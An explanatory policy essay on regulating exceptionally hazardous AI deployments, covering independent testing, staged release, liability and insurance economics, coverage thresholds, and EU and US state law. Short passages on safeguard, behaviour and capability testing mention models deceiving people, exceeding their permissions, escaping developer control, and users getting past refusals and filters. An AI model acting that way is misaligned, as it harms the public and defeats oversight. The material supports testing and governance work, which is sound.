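# Independent testing, staged release and financial provision for exceptionally hazardous AI deployments

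## What is being required, and why testing and money go together

A few AI deployments carry risks well beyond those of ordinary software. A model skilled enough in biology or hacking could help someone kill many people or shut down a power grid. A model that thousands of organisations rely on could fail for all of them at once. Lawmakers, insurers and academics have proposed that whoever releases such a system should meet some combination of five requirements: independent testing, staged release, continuous assessment, recovery arrangements, and money set aside to pay for harm.

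*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the research centre GovAI, describes models that have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts counted no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion among the incidents that leading AI companies had disclosed as of early November.

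### Models, developers and deployers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program and reason across many subjects. Lawmakers often define the class by the amount of computation used in training. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its release, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer uses the model in its own product or operations, as a bank does when it builds a customer-service agent on another company's model. One company can be both. The law tends to place its duties on developers, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a business a developer under New York's statute.

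Many people use a model through the developer's own interface, either a chat application or a connection that other software calls over the internet. Others use it inside a deployer's product, sometimes without knowing it. In both cases the model usually stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor for abuse, change the model quickly or switch it off.

Open-weight release removes that control. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that help determine its output for a given input. Once a developer posts them for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would also hold developers responsible for open-weight releases. It would make all the frontier developers in a chain jointly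 and severally liable for catastrophic harm, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. No legislature has enacted it.

### The five requirements in outline

Suppose a water company wants to use a developer's model that is very good at finding flaws in industrial software.

In independent testing, people the developer does not control examine the model, its safeguards or the developer's procedures. This guards against a developer missing a danger in its own product, or playing one down because a launch date is close.

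Staged release opens access to a model in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the step before. A handful of vetted security teams might get the model first, then the water company and a few like it, and the general public much later or never. If the testers missed something, few people will have access to the model when the mistake is discovered.

A model that looked safe in March may be unsafe by September because users have found new ways to prompt it or the developer has connected it to new tools. Continuous assessment deals with this by measuring risk after release and repeating the safety decision when something changes.

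Recovery arrangements are tested plans to stop a system, undo its effects, restore service and keep dependents running. Stopping a system is easy to plan on paper but often hard to do. If a water company has let its night-shift engineers go because a model does their work, for example, switching the model off is itself a hazard. Dependency is how much users and other systems would lose if the service stopped.

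Financial provision is money or cover that someone commits in advance to pay for harm, recovery or an orderly shutdown. Without it, victims or taxpayers pay when the responsible company cannot. Economists also care about it because it affects how carefully the company behaves beforehand.

### Liability and insurance in plain terms

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and damages are the sum a court awards afterward. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whenever its activity causes harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than reasonable care.

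Insurance moves some of that cost to another company. The insured pays a yearly premium, and the insurer promises to pay claims up to a limit. Many policies have two limits, one for each claim and a larger one for the whole year. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a technology company that has a $5 million limit per claim and faces 50 lawsuits after a data breach. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total, because all 50 suits stem from one event. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the insured pays itself, so some of its own money stays at stake. A reserve is money that an insurer, or a company that insures itself, sets aside for claims it expects to pay.

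Insurance depends on pooling. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss, and each pays a premium of $200,000. The insurer collects $200 million and expects ten losses, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than twenty in a year, which would exceed the premiums, is below one in 500. Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies run on the same AI model, and that the 1% is the chance that the model fails. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails, against $200 million of premiums. Insuring more companies that use the same model only increases the shortfall in that year.

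Insurers call this accumulation, and they have already faced it in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit customers in every country and industry at once. Cyber insurers have responded with high deductibles and caution about how much risk they take on. AI models also come from a small number of companies.

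### The judgment-proof problem

Liability deters a company only as far as the company can pay. If a firm worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, it will pay at most a tenth of that, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest of the debt.

Suppose the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safety programme costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The programme would cut expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million a year, so it is worth its cost to society. But the firm's own expected loss would fall only from $100 million to $50 million a year, so a firm that cares only about money would not pay for it. The same is true of any programme that halves the chance and costs between $50 million and $500 million a year.

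The standard analysis of injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause is the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An injurer with $30,000 of assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such injurers take too little care, and they take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. They also have little reason to buy insurance, because if the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

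An earlier paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, has the compact form. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* the firm's assets and *q* the chance that anyone sues. Society wants the firm to minimise

*x + p(x) · h*

while the firm will in fact minimise

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).*

The *q* matters for AI because an attacker may use a model to write malicious software and, as Schwarcz and Wolff observe, the victim may never learn that AI played a part. If only half of such cases led to a suit, the safety programme would save the firm in the example $25 million.

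Compulsory insurance would give the firm a reason to run the safety programme only if the insurer can see whether the programme exists and works. Suppose the law made the firm buy cover for the full $100 billion at a price equal to the expected loss. (Nobody sells that much; Trout puts the ceiling for one company at about $20 billion.) If the insurer can observe the programme, the premium would be $1 billion a year without it and $500 million with it, so the firm would save $500 million by spending $300 million. If the insurer cannot, the premium is the same either way, and because the firm's own assets are safe, even the old $50 million incentive disappears. Shavell proved both results in 1986, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) again concludes that required insurance tends to improve care where insurers can observe it and to weaken the incentive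 where they cannot. Someone therefore has to inspect the firm, which is the first reason to pair financial provision with independent testing.

Trout, of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, cites strong evidence for the effect from studies of environmental damage, and one study of drilling companies in which an insurance mandate improved outcomes, but doubts that the effect is the main distortion in AI. The simple model assumes that a firm cares only about the money it has now. Real firms also stand to lose future profits, their reputation and their investors' goodwill, and managers have stakes of their own. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times. The race for market share seems to Trout to be a stronger influence.

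The size of the firms has also changed. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt several start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams cites press reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company of that value could survive a $20 billion judgment, but its valuation is not cash, and a catastrophe would drive down its share price just as the claims came in. The harms can also be far larger than $20 billion. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares the worst cases to COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The argument that developers may be unable to pay claims is therefore weak for the richest developers in mid-sized accidents, but strong for smaller developers, and for any developer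 in the worst accidents.

### Why neither half is enough

Liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for harm afterwards. An article in Common Dreams argues that nobody can pay for a catastrophic or existential harm, because money cannot bring back the dead. Such harm can only be controlled beforehand, through licensing, independent testing before deployment and legal power to halt the activity. The article still calls for insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms" as a condition of the licence, so money still has a role for harms that are not irreversible.

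Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, make the contrary case. A rule written in advance requires lawmakers to know which precautions work and to agree that the risk justifies the cost, and in AI they do neither. Liability requires less knowledge and agreement. It grows with the harm and leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows the system best. It also costs the company little if the feared accident never happens, so people who doubt the risk can accept it. Weil and Arnold add that compulsory insurance does little by itself, because a company that no court will hold liable has nothing to insure, and its premium no longer reflects its risk.

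In the 2026 essay, Weil accepts that some harms would bankrupt any defendant or leave no working court to hear the claim, and that even unlimited liability would deter these too little. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. It is about whether liability for harms that defendants can pay for also reduces the risk of harms they can't. Weil thinks it largely does, since protection against model theft, containment during testing and close monitoring of AI agents help prevent both. That is plausible for accidents that grow out of smaller failures of the same kind. It is less clear for a model that helps one user make a pathogen, because there may be no earlier, smaller losses to learn from.

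Shavell's 1983 model suggests how regulation and liability fit together. A regulator who cannot see each firm's risk must set one standard for all, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for riskier ones. Liability corrects for this because firms know their own risk, but it weakens as harm outgrows their assets or lawsuits become unlikely. Using both is generally best, except where firms can pay so little of the harm that adding liability to the standard achieves nothing. Financial provision addresses that exception by making more money available to pay a judgment.

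Tests cover only the behaviour that testers thought to look for in the time they had. The journalist Krywko reported in 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A tester whom the developer picks and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Weil proposes that the verdict come from someone who loses money if it is wrong. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned.

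Cyber insurance is a sobering precedent, though. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how cyber insurers, with their own capital at risk, still relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, because brokers and clients disliked anything more intrusive. Better security earned no discount, and the insurers did little to reduce the risk. An insurer with money at stake but no good test behaves much like the uninformed insurer in Shavell's model. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that governments license independent verifiers to give insurers a basis for setting premiums.

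### What is law in December 2026

Continuous assessment has the most legal backing. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk (risk that can spread at scale across society or the economy) to assess and reduce that risk. According to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

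Independent testing is law in one limited form. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission a yearly outside audit of their compliance, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California has passed measures on standards and registration for auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing them, according to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. State laws address recovery only in part. New York, for example, requires a large developer's safety framework to address incident response. None of these laws requires developers to release in stages or set money aside for harm. Bills in Congress would add outside audits, evaluations before release and powers to suspend a model, but none has become law, according to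 Tam's November 2026 summary, *United States*.

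## Deciding which deployments are covered

The five requirements would be far too expensive for a spelling checker, so every proposal needs a rule for which AI it covers. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed five criteria: the computation used in training, the developer's size, the skills that testing reveals, the harm the model could cause, and the number of people and organisations that rely on it. Most laws combine two or three of them.

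### Training computation

A developer can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶. All three states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

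Erben, Negele and colleagues, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explained the appeal of a threshold based on training computation. Computation roughly tracks capability, a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it against cloud companies' records, and it rises with cost, so the rule falls on companies with money. They still thought 10²⁵ was too low, because it would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommended 10²⁶, to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026, still has 10²⁵.

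The more serious error is to leave out a model that is just as capable but took less computation to train. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses four ways this could happen: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing what another model has learned, enlarging an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a rival then distills it, training a smaller model on its answers with 5 × 10²⁴. The smaller model used a fortieth of the computation and falls below both thresholds, but it would be nearly as dangerous if it were nearly as good at finding software flaws.

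New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to JD Supra. The legislature rewrote the law in 2026, and the new definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has no such clause. Whether EU law covers a distilled model depends on how regulators count "cumulative" computation, a term that Erben and colleagues say needs clarifying.

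Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given skill every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the American laws would no longer apply to it. Erben and colleagues add that the link between training computation and capability has already weakened, partly because newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer.

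### Company size

In the three states, a "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's original test was $100 million spent on computation, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the switch to revenue. A smaller company with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents. But it need not publish a safety framework or summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and it is exempt from Illinois's yearly audit.

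The revenue test spares start-ups the heavier duties, and anyone with a company's accounts can apply it, but revenue is a poor guide to hazard. A company with $200 million of revenue could raise $3 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and post the weights for free. The release would earn almost nothing and nobody could undo it, yet the company would keep its lighter duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

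California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. A company that downloads free weights and removes the safeguards with a little retraining also appears to fall outside the law altogether, because the definition of a frontier developer covers only those that have themselves used the required computation.

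### Measured capability

Testing for the dangerous capability itself measures the hazard more directly. State laws let large developers set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but require them to publish how they define and assess those thresholds. A developer may use several tiers. In biology, a lower tier might be helping someone with ordinary university training to make a known pathogen, and a higher tier helping specialists to design a new one. In cyber, the tiers might run from finding familiar kinds of flaw to breaking into a well-defended network unaided. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

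A capability test would identify both the distilled copy and the small company's open-weight model. But the results come only after training, and only if somebody has paid for good tests, so lawmakers need another way to decide who must run them. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 GovAI paper, makes this argument and treats computation as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

The other weakness is that developers set their own thresholds. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine, but none of the three laws sets a minimum for the thresholds in that framework, so a company that chooses lenient ones has less to comply with.

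### The size of the possible harm

All three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
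- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. New York also excludes falls in share value. Legislators changed the number of victims required. An earlier California draft set it at 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and New York's original law set it at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

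The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines such harm differently, as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over any 12 months. It covers general-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations and has no revenue test. Its definition determines when a developer must pay after harm occurs, whereas the state definitions determine what developers must assess and report beforehand.

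| Event involving a frontier model | State laws | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a nerve agent leaves 30 dead and 40 seriously injured | Catastrophic: 70 victims | Below the line |
| Three unrelated attackers get such help in one year, and each kills 40 people | Below the line: 40 victims per incident | Catastrophic: 120 deaths in 12 months |
| A faulty grid controller blacks out a region for two days, with few injuries and little damage | Below the line | Catastrophic, if the disruption is "significant" |
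| Doctors follow wrong dosing advice and 200 patients die | Outside the definition: none of the three behaviours | Catastrophic |

The state definitions are stricter about mid-sized attacks but cover almost no accidents in ordinary use. This is a serious omission for financial provision, because an outage or a repeated error can bankrupt a company just as an attack can. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the same gap in incident reporting, where California and the EU have no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to count.

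### Reach and dependency

The EU AI Act partly considers the number of users. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale through the products built on these models, and must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. It considers reach when doing so, and presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

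Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the definition of systemic risk is too narrow. On their reading, a risk counts only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in others. An older model could therefore run the scheduling for every hospital in a country and still pose no systemic risk in law. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even though its customers and faults have not changed. They would define systemic risk by the harm and state separately which developers owe duties.

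Counting users is also a weak measure of dependency. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They worry mainly about bias, such as a political slant repeated across millions of conversations, and think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. Their study excludes use in infrastructure, healthcare and finance. By their measure, a model that rewrites emails for five million people ranks far above one that 30 electricity companies use to balance supply and demand, although losing the electricity model would hurt many more people. A test for dependency has to measure what users would lose and how quickly they could switch, which are matters for recovery planning.

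### Covering a model or covering a use

The hazard of a deployment depends on what the model can act on, how fast it acts and whether a person checks its actions first. A mistake by a model in a document tool produces a bad summary, which the reader may notice. If the same model, with identical weights and test scores, controls a power grid, a mistake could cut off electricity to a city before anyone has looked at it.

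State laws cover the model. They define "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to someone else, so the developer has the same duties for both products and the grid operator has none. The Future of Life Institute's bill also exempts deployers such as the grid operator.

The EU covers both. Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, which it identifies by use, including use in critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless someone substantially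 modifies them afterward. A grid controller installed before December 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the rules.

The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component", one of the terms used to decide whether a system is high-risk. AI that serves only efficiency or convenience no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health or safety still does. An operator should therefore not be able to exempt its controller from the rules by calling it an efficiency tool.

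The case for covering the model, according to Schwab and colleagues, is that training fixes its capabilities, every product built on it inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. One reason to cover the use is that most countries have no frontier developer within their regulators' reach. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, and found that duties mostly fall on deployers, platforms and firms that regulators already supervised. Of the 20, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

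Whether a rule should apply to a model or to a particular use of it depends on the hazard. A model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous whoever uses it, so the rule has to apply to the model itself. It has to apply to the use when the danger is that the system breaks or makes mistakes.

### Fixed lines or case-by-case designation

With a fixed threshold, a company can tell in advance whether the rules apply, and the regulator does not have to investigate each model first. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Knowing in advance would matter even more if covered developers had to find billions of dollars of insurance, because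 they could not arrange it in the week of a launch.

Designation lets a regulator assess models individually, so it can cover a distilled copy or an unusually autonomous system. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. However, designation is slower and works only if the regulator knows the model exists. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who expect vague criteria to produce uneven and politically influenced decisions.

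The EU combines a compute threshold with case-by-case assessment. A model that crosses 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be covered, but its developer can contest this with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and Erben and colleagues point out that the threshold need not be perfect when this power exists. This is the soundest arrangement now in law, although it still classifies models rather than their uses.

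### A decision sequence

No statute joins all these tests together. A regulator or a company's board could take them in this order:

1. **Count the computation.** Treat a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations as covered until tests give good reason to release it. Above 10²⁶, check the state laws too.
2. **Trace its origins.** Do the same for a smaller model if its developer distilled, fine-tuned or enlarged a covered one, or if it matches a covered one on benchmarks.
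3. **Test for dangerous skills** in biology, cyber and autonomous action. A model that crosses a threshold is covered whatever its developer earns.
4. **Ask whether anyone could recall it.** If the developer plans to release the weights, run the tests with the safeguards removed, before the release.
5. **List the uses.** For each, write down what the model can act on and the worst credible result of an error, an attack or an outage. Cover the use if that result could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, cause $1 billion of damage or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, adding up related incidents over 12 months.
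6. **Add up the dependents.** Cover the service if its customers' combined loss from one shared failure would pass the same line, even when no single customer's would.
7. **Assign the duties.** The developer answers for the model's skills and the deployer for the use. Let revenue affect deadlines and paperwork only.
8. **Decide what reopens the question,** such as new tools, retraining, a jump in users or a fixed date.

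Suppose a developer used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model from scratch, and testers found no dangerous skills in it. The first four steps place no duties on the developer. Step 5 covers a company that connects the model to a power grid, but not one that uses it to summarise documents. If 3,000 hospitals later start using the document tool to write discharge instructions, step 6 may cover it too.

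## Commissioning independent testing and judging it

Once a deployment falls under the rules, outside testers must assess how dangerous it is. Whoever commissions the tests must decide what question they should answer, who will run them, what access and time the testers get, what they must report, and who may act on a bad result.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at both biology and hacking, and a grid operator wants to use it in a control room.

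### Five kinds of examination

People use the words "testing" and "audit" for at least five different jobs.

| Examination | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Can the model, pushed hard, help someone make a known pathogen or break into a defended network? | Whether users of the released product could get that help |
| Safeguard test | Can determined users get past the refusals, filters and account checks? | Whether a trick invented next month will work |
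| Behaviour test | Does the model deceive people or exceed its permissions when nobody asked it to? | What it does in situations the testers did not imagine |
| System test | Does the finished product, with its tools and human operators, fail safely? | What the same model would do in another product |
| Compliance audit | Did the developer do what its safety framework promised? | Whether the promises were good enough |

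Capability testers need a version of the model with its refusals switched off. If they use the public version and it declines every question about pathogens, the test shows that it refuses but doesn't measure its knowledge. A high score is close to conclusive evidence that the model has a capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because better prompts, more computing time or a little extra training might have raised the score. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability.

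A safeguard test, by contrast, needs the exact version that the public will get. If testers make *n* separate attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 failed attempts, that limit is one success in 1,000. If users then made a million similar attempts in a year, up to 1,000 could succeed. The formula also does not account for real attackers learning from one another's failures.

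In a behaviour test, the testers might give the model a routine task in a simulated company, leave a password file within reach and watch whether it stays within its permissions. A system test is more useful for the grid operator, who needs to know what happens when a sensor feed drops out, two instruments disagree or the engineer on duty is slow to respond. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, find that AI agents are gaining capability faster than reliability, meaning consistency, robustness and predictability. They want insurers to run or require performance tests and simulated attacks, and in some cases "chaos testing", where engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest copes.

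An audit, by contrast, checks whether a developer did what it promised. If the developer's framework promises a week of biology testing by two outside experts before each release, and the records show that both experts came for the week, the auditor passes the developer, although a week may have been far too short. Audits also depend on how firm the developer's commitments are. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes a typical framework sentence, "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find a company to have broken.

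A commissioner has to ask a narrower question than "Is the model safe?", which nobody can answer. For biology, the question could be how much further, if at all, people with a biology degree get on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure when they use the model instead of a search engine. The commissioner should also write down beforehand which result would delay the release, because a company with a launch date can explain away almost any figure afterwards.

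### Choosing the testers

The EU's code of practice has the most detailed rules on testers, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces them. An evaluator counts as independent and external if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its affiliates, and if the developer does not control its conclusions. This definition still allows the developer to pay the evaluator. Evaluators must know the field of risk, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. They can show competence through a doctorate or equivalent research experience in the field, authorship of a published and widely used test, or three years of relevant work.

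Few organisations employ virologists, professional hackers and power engineers at once, so our developer and grid operator will probably need several testers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allows for this by requiring auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists.

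### Access, effort and time

Signatories of the Code must give outside evaluators adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that includes its internal activity, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get the developer's standing instructions to the model, past test results, and enough computing power and engineering help to repeat runs and fix bugs, because a bug in the test software can make a model look much weaker than it is.

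The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. Otherwise it could patch the specific prompts that had worked without fixing the underlying weakness, and the next test would make the product look better than it is.

Words like "adequate" and "as appropriate" give the developer wide discretion over how much access to grant, and the Code also lets the developer weigh the security risk of opening up the model. A careful tester will therefore want the contract to name each kind of access, and will publish what the developer refused.

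The Code treats a period of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also calls for testers whose elicitation skills match those of the people who might misuse the model. These two standards can conflict when the risk is hacking. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes a serious outside attacker as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Ten people would put in roughly 600 working days over three months, compared with 60 for three testers over 20 business days. The testers will not find everything such a team would unless they have many more people or automate much of the work.

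The testers also need to finish early enough to leave time for repairs before the launch. Four weeks of testing, two of repairs, one to repeat the failed tests and one for the board to decide add up to eight weeks. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the practical approach is to run the long tests on a nearly final version and then repeat a sample on the version that ships. If the sample gives different results, the long test results no longer apply to the released version.

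Test results also go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, the newest models at the end of a yearly audit cycle can handle tasks eight times as long as the newest models could at the start. An annual audit can show whether a company keeps its promises, but it is far too infrequent to test the safety of each model, and testing has to continue after release.

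### The report and who may act on it

Illinois has the fullest list of what an auditor must write. The report has to describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, with an explanation of each material deviation and any recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out
- who took part in the audit, and any conflicts of interest they had
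- the method and the kinds of information reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions where it can. It may make the same redactions in the copy the state sees, so the most worrying pages could be hidden from the regulator. The developer can also make the auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

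A bad audit in Illinois does not stop a release. The attorney general can sue over violations, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. New York's original law went further and barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature removed that prohibition in 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

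The EU's Code connects test results to the release decision more directly. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria the signatory itself wrote. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

Only the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let an outside examiner's finding trigger a government order to halt a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the procedure. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one. Renewing the order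 would require a new finding. The developer could seek a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

A company that commissions tests voluntarily has to put such powers into the contract. Our grid operator could insist that the testers' full report goes to its board, that the testers may tell the regulator about a serious danger, and that nobody connects the model to live equipment until the board has answered each serious finding in writing.

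### What the regimes require

The EU's voluntary Code deals more with model testing than any of the American laws do. Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on the relevant benchmarks, and nothing else known about it may point to a material increase in risk. The reference model can be one that reached the market before the Code was published, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer can therefore skip outside testing by comparing a new model with an old one that no outsider tested.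 If the old model later loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the skipped work.

The second exception applies when a developer searches for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any. The developer must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must count the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible while testers are scarce, but the developer decides for itself how much the uncertainty matters.

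*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also requires a developer to check for itself each year, or sooner if something important changes, whether its framework is adequate and whether it is following it. Illinois does the reverse, requiring an outsider to check compliance but not requiring any outside test of a model. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they took part, but the act sets no minimum for their involvement.

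Illinois's governor signed the act on 6 July 2026. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Three technology industry groups opposed the bill because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that checking a company against its own framework does not require agreement on what counts as safe. The reply is convincing for a compliance audit, but it would not apply to an examiner who had to judge whether a model is safe enough.

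Sources disagree about whether New York requires independent audits because the law changed. Davis Wright Tremaine described a yearly independent audit in December 2025, which was correct for the version the governor had signed. The amended law does not require an audit, as both Cooley and the NYU centre report. Large developers in New York must still disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

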